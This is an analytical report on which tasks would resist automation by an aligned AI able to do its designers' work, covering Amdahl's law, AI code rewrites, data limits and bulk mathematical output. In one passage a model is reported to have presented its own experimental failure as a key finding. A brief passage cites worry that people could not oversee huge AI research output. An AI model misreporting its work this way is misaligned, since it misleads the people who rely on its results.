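# Which tasks would resist automation even by an AI able to do its designers' work

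## What is being supposed, and in what ways can a task resist automation?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Up to now people have designed the machines and have gone on doing whatever the machines could not. Artificial intelligence (AI) might take over the designing as well, and writers on AI disagree about what would follow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the answer to vary from task to task. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* rejects two extreme answers. One is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would transform the world within days, solving every scientific and practical problem almost at once. The other is that a shortage of data or the slowness of society would hold progress back so much that extra intelligence would add very little. Which tasks would resist automation depends on what the machine can do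 and on what it means for a task to resist.

### The supposition

Suppose there is a general AI that can do all the work of its designers and is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its designers or users want. In this report, "designer-level AI" means an AI of this kind.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the designers' work, AI research and development, into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many computers, and step in when a large one starts to fail. Then they analyse the results, which leads to new ideas. The paper's examples of automation range from an AI that only proposes hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage, which is the case "designer-level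 AI" refers to here.

Alignment removes one reason a task might stay undone, which is that the AI refuses it or quietly does it badly. But an aligned AI that sincerely tries to design a safe bridge can still miscalculate, as a conscientious engineer can.

The question singles out an AI's designers, rather than doctors or plumbers, because an AI that could do their work could design a better AI. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man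 need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Supposing that the AI is aligned roughly amounts to granting Good's condition.

Designer-level AI needs less ability than Good's machine, since it only has to match its designers. His remark still applies to it to the extent that design is intellectual work. But even on Good's own account, design is not wholly intellectual, because it includes experiments, which happen in the world and can't be hurried. In the introduction to the same paper, he expects the right settings for such a machine, and even the philosophy behind its design, to come from successive approximation through speculation, theory and experiment.

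Supposing that an AI can do all its designers' work leaves several things open. The AI may have robots to direct, or only a screen and an internet connection. It might be able to do a surgeon's or a notary's work but have no legal right to hold the licence or sign the deed, and no way to answer for a mistake in court. It might also work no faster than its designers, taking a year to do a year's work.

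Finally, a task can resist automation because the machine costs too much. Good reports that B. V. Bowden told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that anyone who could build one could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the money. Even if he was right, a machine that costs more to run than a person's wage will not replace that person, however capable it is.

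Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", specifies some of what the supposition leaves open. His powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person working through a computer, and can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

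So powerful AI is more capable than designer-level AI has to be. Amodei specifies its speed and numbers, but not its motives. When he repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his first question about the country of geniuses was whether it is hostile or shares human values. He also forecasts there that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, which bears directly on this report's supposition.

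No public AI system could do its designers' work by late 2026, though the best were strong at tasks whose answers a computer could check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Faisal's account of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models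 the everyday work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the requirements that apply to a human employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment with too small an allowance of text for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of those newer models, nor any of four others, met the employee standard. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more positive in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), judging Anthropic's model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, with gaps in taste and judgment. AI can also matter to its designers before it can do all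 of their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI.

### Three ways to resist

A task resists automation if the AI cannot do it, if the AI can do it but not much sooner than people can, or if people do not want or allow the AI to do it.

The AI cannot predict next Saturday's lottery numbers, because nothing that anyone could know beforehand determines them. An AI without a body also cannot carry a sofa upstairs, but it could if somebody connected it to a suitable robot. Each claim that the AI "cannot" do a task therefore needs to specify whether it cannot do it with the means at hand or with any means at all.

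An AI can be perfectly competent at a task and still be no faster if the task includes a fixed waiting time, meaning time set by a natural process or a procedure, which more labour does not shorten. An AI could measure, knead and bake as well as any baker, but the dough would still need a couple of hours to rise. A month's notice on a flat is also a fixed waiting time, set by a contract.

People may also keep tasks from an AI that could do them well and promptly. A mother may want to read the bedtime story herself, and the law may require human witnesses for a will. Either people's preferences or the law can keep a task from an AI, even when the other would allow it. Alignment, if anything, strengthens this kind of resistance. An AI that was indifferent to its users' wishes might find a way around them, but an aligned one, as Amodei notes in passing, would not want to break laws or harm people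 to get something done.

The distinction matters because each kind of resistance must be overcome in a different way. Teaching a child to swim resists automation in all three ways. An AI with no body cannot hold the child up in the water, the child needs weeks of practice whoever the teacher is, and the parents may insist on a human teacher. A robot body would remove only the first obstacle, and the child would still need weeks of practice even if the parents accepted an AI teacher.

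### Labour and elapsed time

"Faster" can mean that a job takes fewer hours of labour or that it takes less elapsed time, the time from start to finish. A bread machine saves its owner perhaps twenty minutes of kneading, but the loaf is ready no earlier. If one person needs eight hours to empty a flat, four people may do it in two, which saves six hours of elapsed time but no labour.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a gain of 1.8 times. Because these are hours of active human work, they are good evidence about how much labour the newer model saves. They are weaker evidence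 about how much sooner the program would be ready, since that also depends on how long each trial run takes.

It also matters whether extra labour comes from more workers or faster ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns against picturing a tenfold boost to a researcher's labour as a team of ten, since ten people do not get ten times as much done per hour as one. She instead pictures a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. The bubble also illustrates a limit of speed, because a test that takes a day outside takes ten days inside. The faster the researcher thinks, the larger the share of time spent waiting.

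### Amdahl's law

A formula called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of this effect. Computer scientists use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors at once, but it applies just as well to a research project or a house move.

Take a job that now lasts a time T. Let f be the fraction of that time which nothing can shorten, and suppose that the AI does everything else s times as fast. The stubborn part still lasts fT. The rest used to last (1 − f)T and now lasts (1 − f)T/s. The new elapsed time is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is the old elapsed time divided by the new one. T cancels, which leaves:

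speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows without bound, the second term in the bracket approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. This limit is 10 when f is 10% and 100 when f is 1%. Mississippi State University's *Parallel Computing Theory*, a tutorial for users of large computers, works through the 10% case for ten, a hundred and a thousand processors. The 1% case follows from the same formula.

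| How much faster the AI does the rest (s) | Speed-up if f = 10% | Speed-up if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91.0 |
| no limit | 10 | 100 |

If an AI does 90 days of a 100-day project a hundred times as fast but does not speed up the other ten, the project takes 10.9 days. Those ten days, once a tenth of the total, are now about 92% of it. Making the AI ten times faster again would save less than one more day, while halving the ten days without changing the AI would save five. Even a step that once took one day in a hundred, and that nobody had reason to examine, can become the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole project.

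All three kinds of resistance can contribute to f, but in different ways. Fixed waiting time counts directly. A task counts at the time people take to do it if they keep it for themselves, or if they can do it and the AI can't. If neither people nor the AI can do a task that the job depends on, the job never finishes and there is no speed-up to calculate. Some tasks resist automation without holding anything up, such as the bedtime story, which doesn't delay anyone's research.

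Amodei's two extremes correspond to different values of f. Someone who expects the world to change within days takes f to be close to zero nearly everywhere, and someone who expects intelligence to add very little takes it to be close to one. The formula does not determine which of them is right, because f is an input to it.

The value of f is also not always constant. The Mississippi State tutorial points out that coordinating many processors adds overhead, which can grow with their number and make the real gain smaller than the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate the gain. The AI may find a way to do without the slow step, and the derivation adds the two parts together as if one had to end before the other began. Work that overlaps with the waiting adds nothing to the elapsed time, as when a cook makes soup while the dough rises.

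The formula also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson and Barsis objected in 1988 that scientists with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem and spend as long on it as before. The gain is then how much more work gets done in a fixed time. If a tenth of that time goes on a part of the work that cannot grow, and a hundred processors share the work in the other nine tenths, the amount done is 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or 90.1 times what one processor would do in the same time. A patient waiting for one particular drug faces Amdahl's limit, but a government that wants as many new drugs as possible within ten years, and does not much mind which, may get closer to the 90-fold gain if there is enough capacity to develop many drugs at once.

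## What could an AI that does its designers' work take over?

An AI that can do its designers' work could take over a job by doing it or by building another system that does it. If it does the job itself, it is limited to the skills its designers have, but those skills are broader than their job title suggests.

### The designers' skills

Most of what AI designers do resembles work done in many other offices. Besides writing programs and running experiments, they use mathematics, much of it statistics and linear algebra, to work out whether a training method should succeed and whether a half-percent improvement is real or due to chance. Senior designers also manage people, and nearly all designers have to persuade others, for example to get a colleague to drop a favourite idea or an executive to pay for more computers.

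Software developers in every other industry use the same skills as AI designers, and so do statisticians, actuaries, financial analysts, most economists, and engineers whose product is a drawing or a file. A tax adviser knows things that an AI designer doesn't, but that knowledge is in books, and the work is reading rules, applying them to a client's figures and explaining the result. An AI that could do its designers' work could probably learn the desk part of all these jobs by reading.

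The more the settings of two jobs differ, the less their shared skills show that an AI able to do one could do the other. AI designers persuade other engineers, who mostly accept a graph as an argument, but that is poor evidence that they could persuade a jury. Somebody who manages a dozen researchers may not be able to run a hospital. Here "designers" means the researchers and engineers who design, train and test the models. AI companies also employ lawyers, recruiters and people who negotiate for electricity, but supposing that an AI could do their work too would assume much of the answer.

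*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of scientific research, reports that literature search, drafting and coding were comparatively easy to automate, while checking results, dropping weak ideas and handling exceptions were much harder. In the most advanced systems it covers, AI does substantial pieces of the work and people decide whether to accept them.

### Two large rewrites

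In programming, 2026 brought two cases in which AI did jobs that the teams say they would not otherwise have taken on.

Bun is a toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, and his team had written most of it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release all the memory a program uses. When they forgot, Bun leaked memory or crashed. Another language, Rust, handles most of this automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

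Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate patterns from Zig to Rust, and had it record the answers in a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another made the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. At first they undid one another's work, until Sumner changed their instructions.

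The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code compiled, so it could not yet run. Fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours. The remaining days went to getting the program to work, passing Bun's existing tests and cleaning up. Those tests make over a million checks on each operating system, and Sumner adopted the new code only when all of them passed.

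Sumner puts the price at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That estimate does not look inflated. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes an earlier conversion at the software company Sentry, where about ten engineers took a year and a half to move 95,000 lines from JavaScript to the related language TypeScript. Even if they spent only half their time on it, each engineer converted fewer than 13,000 lines per year of full-time work, while Sumner's estimate would require each engineer to translate nearly 180,000.

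Eleven days instead of a year is a speed-up of about 33 times. But on the eleventh day the team had only adopted the new code internally. Bun (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August, 109 days after the work began. Measured to that date, the speed-up is 3.3 times, or a little over 4 if a translation by hand would also have needed three months between internal adoption and stable release. Both 3.3 and 4 are probably too low, because the release also included new features and fixes for many older bugs. The translation introduced 19 known bugs, which the team fixed. Most of them came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

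Some of Bun's users were unimpressed. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objected in July that the $165,000 appeared to leave out the cost of the testing machines and everything the team had spent since the 11 days. He counted 2,475 proposed changes from the project's AI account still waiting for approval, up from 1,277 eighteen days earlier, and estimated that the testing system would have to run nonstop for 86 days to clear them. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reported that the project had over 5,000 proposed changes open by mid-August, and listed the release dates that Sumner had announced and missed. AI had made changes so easy to write that testing and accepting them seems to have become the bottleneck.

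GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, rewrote the software that runs its AI coding assistant, Copilot. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and that a rewrite this large was not affordable before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises his accounts. The job took about three and a half months, $120,000 for the AI and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time, and he thinks it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the rewrite was finished about three and a half to seven times faster.

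GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer" with the migration. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates built the connections to other programs and reviewed the work. The team replaced the old code piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 separate sets of changes, made while the team kept releasing new versions. This gradual approach may partly explain why the job took GitHub months when Bun's translation took days.

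AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification, so a translated piece is right if it behaves as the original did. A new program has no original to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do and how it should feel to use. The two cases are therefore strong evidence that AI can take over programming in bulk when the right answers already exist, but much weaker evidence about other occupations.

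### Building systems for other work

For work that the designers cannot do themselves, the case rests on an argument from what they can build:

1. AI designers can build systems that learn tasks which the designers cannot do.
2. A designer-level AI can do whatever its designers do.
3. So it can build systems that learn tasks which it cannot do.
4. Some of those systems could control robots, so the conclusion extends to physical work.

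Designers have many times built systems that outperform them at a task. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which none of its builders could do by hand, and chess programs beat the engineers who wrote them.

An AI that can do its designers' work would have their skill, but it wouldn't automatically have the training data, computers, time, and means of testing that they need to build a system. It could take over whatever its designers could eventually have automated with the same resources, and it would get there sooner only to the extent that a shortage of their labour was holding them back. If no team of people could build a robot plumber from the available data, however long they worked, the AI's ability to do its designers' work gives no reason to expect that it could build one.

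The fullest early account of automated AI development is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler observes that the tasks open to automation include those of AI research, so AI can speed up its own development. Good had pictured a machine that designs a cleverer machine, but Drexler pictures many systems, some narrow and some broad, that provide what he calls AI services, such as translating a text or designing a part. One of these is "the service of developing new services". With it, a society could come ever closer to having a service for every task without needing one machine that can do everything.

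Drexler also distinguishes being able to learn a task from being able to do it. A first-year medical student can learn surgery but cannot yet do it. Steps 1 to 3 likewise lead to a system that can learn surgery but has not yet learned it. Drexler's list of development tasks runs from choosing a task, through design, training and testing, to deployment, feedback from use and upgrades. Feedback from use has to come from users, so at least that part of development depends on the world outside the laboratory.

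### Practice and data

Tom Reed (2026) uses that dependence to argue, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that surpasses people at everything. He says that getting good at most things takes practice, and that practice needs a supply of problems, which comes only from "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time".

Programming is the exception, because programs are text and the internet holds an enormous number of them. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice, and Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He notes that Anthropic's Claude writes compellingly about the board game Dominion but is not much good at it. He does not expect better learning methods to close the gap, because a system that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some, and he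 thinks there is none for many tasks.

AI companies now fill such gaps with training environments, which are artificial tasks that a computer can score. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, where one engineer spends a week building one to correct a single observed failure. This part of his argument is weak against an AI that can do its designers' work, because by assumption it could do that engineer's work too, and a thousand copies could make a thousand environments in the same week.

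The copies would still have to know what counts as success, and Reed's argument is stronger on this point. SWE-Bench is a standard set of programming problems taken from real projects, whose maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A laboratory with no access to real customers, patients or voters could raise its scores for years and mistake the higher scores for greater ability.

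Simulation can replace practice where people already know the rules. A chess program can learn by playing itself, because a computer can apply the rules and tell who has won. A simulated customer, however, has only the preferences that somebody programmed into it. Reed, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that what people will pay for a new product does not exist until they have had the chance to buy it, so cleverer analysis could not discover it beforehand. Simulation should therefore help a designer-level AI a great deal in engineering but much less in commerce or politics.

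Another reply is that people manage without an internet's worth of examples. A new employee arrives with general knowledge, learns by watching and making mistakes, and is useful within months. An AI that learned this way, which researchers call continual learning, would not need the data in advance. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could develop such an AI, because the laboratory would lack a varied set of real problems for testing. That seems too pessimistic, since it could use unfamiliar games, newly invented programming languages and its own constantly changing work. AI designers also learn on the job, picking up new methods from colleagues and failed experiments. An AI that could keep doing all of their work would therefore already have some of the ability that Reed thinks would be missing. It is an open question whether an AI that learns quickly from experiments on AI would learn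 as quickly from patients or diplomats.

Copies can also pool what they learn. Drexler gives the example of self-driving vehicles, where what one car learns at an awkward junction can be used to train all of them. If a human apprentice needs 8,000 hours to learn a trade, about four years, then a thousand copies in a thousand workplaces would collect 8,000 hours of experience in one working day. Together they would see far more variety than any apprentice. But each copy would have only one day's experience, so none would have seen how its repairs held up over a winter. Somebody also has to let the copies in, tolerate their mistakes and agree to share the records. Reed expects the owners of such records to gain bargaining power, and thinks AI companies may end up running businesses themselves to get the records.

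Reed's objection is therefore mostly about how soon the AI could take over other work, and he does not think that superintelligence is impossible. The objection is strong against the claim that an AI sealed in a data centre could become a competent surgeon or chief executive within weeks, but much weaker against the claim that an AI able to do its designers' work, if used throughout the economy, would learn most desk jobs within a few years. Much depends on how far skill at one task carries over to tasks the AI has never practised. The record up to late 2026 fits Reed's view, since models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer and still lag in judgment. But AI companies have also put much of their effort into programming, so the record does not show how well the same methods would work elsewhere.

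### Physical work

Practice material is scarcest for manual work. Programmers leave a written record of their work, but nobody writes down how hard to grip a wet plate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Robots have welded car bodies for decades because each body arrives in the same place at the same angle, whereas the objects in a kitchen are arranged differently every evening.

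The same divide appears within research. *AutoResearch AI* finds the case for autonomous AI most credible where results are structured and a computer can run and check them quickly. Automation has accordingly moved faster in computing and mathematics than in laboratory biology, chemistry and medicine, where someone has to handle materials and then wait. Reed similarly lists acting through a computer as something AI agents can do now and puts robotics "later".

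A designer-level AI would help with much of this. Designing a robot is largely desk work, in mechanics, electronics and control software. Simulation can supply some of the practice because the relevant physics is known, although cloth, mud and skin are hard to simulate well. Robots can also pool their experience, as self-driving cars do. But unlike a program, which can be copied in moments, each robot takes metal, motors and factory time to build, and it wears out. To collect 8,000 hours of practice in a day, the AI would need a thousand robots practicing for eight hours each. Each robot would also have to cost less than the wages it replaced.

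The AI could enter some physical trades without robots, by directing people. For example, it could diagnose a faulty tap through a householder's phone camera and explain how to change the washer. A plumber would lose that work even though a person still did the physical part. Knowing what to do is a small part of picking fruit or lifting patients in and out of bed, so people would keep doing those jobs until robots could do them well and cheaply enough.

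## Can thinking be automated in very large amounts?

Once an AI can do some kind of thinking, people can buy that kind of thinking in bulk, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy onto as many machines as are available. Robots are different, since each one needs its own metal and motors. Each new mathematician takes about 25 years to raise and educate. A model takes months and a great deal of money to train, but each extra copy costs only the chips it runs on and the electricity they use. Every copy starts with everything the original learned and works for as long as the chips have power.

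### A trillion tokens a day

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. Models that reason write out their intermediate steps before answering. Companies charge by the token, so a customer who wants more thinking pays for more tokens.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much a large staff of AI researchers would write. He supposes 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. Together they would produce 864 billion tokens a day, which he rounds to a trillion. He compares this with 1,000 human researchers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. They would read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day averaged over seven days, which he rounds to 100 million. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times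 as much as the people could read. This ratio compares tokens with words, but converting the tokens to words and using the unrounded figures only lowers it to about 7,600.

The assumed speed is high. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that its Blackwell chips had passed 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, but that was with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model than the best of 2026. In the calculation, the agents also never stop, and the human readers do nothing but read. Lermen accepts that an agent will sometimes have to wait for an experiment, but he expects other agents to use its chips in the meantime, and he assumes that there are enough computers for the experiments as well. But the conclusion holds under much less generous assumptions. If the agents ran at a tenth of the speed and were idle half the time, they would still write nearly 400 times what the 1,000 people could read.

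Lermen worries that people could not supervise so much work. The total is a poor measure of useful output, because most of it would be rough working that nobody needs to read. It will also grow, because the world's computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, capacity would double almost seven times in four years, so the same share of the world's chips would produce about a hundred times as many tokens in 2030.

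Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models wrote about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a set of test tasks from AI research. By this measure, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. The authors allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

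This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and it counts computers now used much of the time to answer customers. The conversion seems even weaker. The models that wrote 500,000 tokens in eight hours averaged only about 17 tokens a second, probably because they spent much of that time waiting for their programs to run. One of Lermen's agents would write as much in just over eight minutes, but its programs would not finish any sooner. The 20 million is therefore an estimate of how much thinking the computers could supply, and research also needs other things, such as time for programs to run.

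In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) make a rough guess that a typical result in a recent batch of AI mathematics took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Pairing the two low figures and the two high figures gives a price of $50 to $100 per million tokens. At that price, a trillion tokens would cost $50 million to $100 million, which few buyers could pay every day. But a researcher's day of 500,000 tokens would cost only $25 to $50. If it really took ten times as many tokens, it would cost $250 to $500, which is comparable to a professional's daily pay. Chan and colleagues also cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

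### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

The largest public test of what this much thinking can achieve was in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

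OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues class only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. Bulk thinking might be expected to do best at finding these, since one exception refutes a general statement and a machine can check a great many cases. Most of the other results are general proofs, which blind search would be very unlikely to produce. Ninety of the problems appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems, though AI models compiled the ranking.

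The model produced one of the best-known results outside the standard procedure. In a 199-page paper, it proved that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computing, so the three-hour average is a fair guide to most of the batch but not to its hardest parts.

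By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error in one of them, since the other two depended on the same construction. Bulk work can spread mistakes in this way when later pieces build on earlier ones. The release's 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions, for example, relies on two other papers from the same batch. Leech and colleagues also count 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

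The model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3%. If each failure cost as much as a success, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem on which the model made progress. Even the higher figure is about what a mathematician earns in a month or two, and few mathematicians would expect to settle a well-known open problem in that time.

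Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a smaller batch in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, read this as the price of each solution, although OpenAI's wording better fits a total for all ten. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in all. If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost about 50 times as much as the successful attempt alone. That would be about $10,000 if the $2,000 covered all ten solutions, or $100,000 if it covered one.

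The value of the mathematics is harder to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372, but people need time to do that. He allowed that AI could also understand and apply the results, for anyone content to leave that to it. A designer-level AI might well be able to do both, and then the delay would affect only people who wanted to understand the results themselves.

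### Trying again

Most of the October results needed only one attempt, but a buyer of bulk thinking can also have the model try the same problem many times. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
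|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that succeeds in only one try in a thousand is almost sure to succeed at least once in 5,000 tries. At a few hundred dollars each, those tries would cost well over a million dollars, so this approach suits problems that are either cheap to attempt or very valuable to solve.

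An average success rate does not show how much repetition would help. If the model had a 9.3% chance of making progress on each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, ten attempts at each would have produced progress on about 62% of them. But the published totals also fit a case in which the model was certain to make progress on 372 problems and had no chance with the rest, so nine more attempts at each would have added nothing.

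Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, try to fix faults in real programs, and checked the answers with each program's own tests. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. If all the faults had been equally hard, then by the formula 27 attempts would have solved 99% of them. For nearly half of the faults, the model's chance of success must have been very small or zero.

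Checking the answers mattered as much as generating them. Where the researchers had no automatic check, they tried taking the most common answer or having another model score the answers. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers. If one of a thousand attempts is a correct proof, someone with a proof checker can find it easily, but the attempts are of little use to someone who has to read them all. Much of what people do at work has no automatic check.

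### Cutting hard thinking into pieces

An older idea than repeating whole trains of thought was to divide a single one among many thinkers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). A person answers a question with the help of assistants, who can each call on their own assistants, and so on. If everybody splits their question into ten, the sixth round reaches a million people, each with only a small piece to think about. Christiano was interested in safety. People can supervise small steps, so an AI that learned to imitate the whole tree might be both very capable and trustworthy.

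The underlying hypothesis, factored cognition, is that a hard problem can be solved by combining small pieces of thinking from workers who each see little of the whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a form of it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), on puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network. Their system learned to solve the puzzles without seeing the correct answers to whole problems. But a simple program split the puzzles into parts, and the right way to split them was already known.

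Ought, a nonprofit, tested the idea with people. In one experiment, programmers took turns working on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next, who had never seen the puzzle. They solved some of the puzzles, but every newcomer had to spend part of the ten minutes working out what the notes meant. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought asked whether judges who each saw a single step of an argument about a text could together judge the whole argument. The pilot used arguments containing only claims and quotations, which Ought considered too simple for its eventual purposes.

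Some understanding may be impossible to divide among workers. A physics problem might require linear algebra, which nobody can learn in ten minutes, and the next worker cannot build on what the last one only partly learned. The workers in a large enough tree could in principle write their own textbook and look things up in it, but the labour would be enormous.

Ought turned to language models at about this time, and dividing up the work was more successful with them. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues split questions about scientific papers into steps, looked for the step that went wrong and split that one further. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%. People still had to find the right steps for each new kind of question.

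In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a team at OpenAI that included Christiano summarised whole books by dividing up the work. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until only one was left. Only about 5% of the results matched the quality of summaries written by people, and many read like lists of events. A detail in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter thirty, and a worker who sees only chapter two has no reason to keep it.

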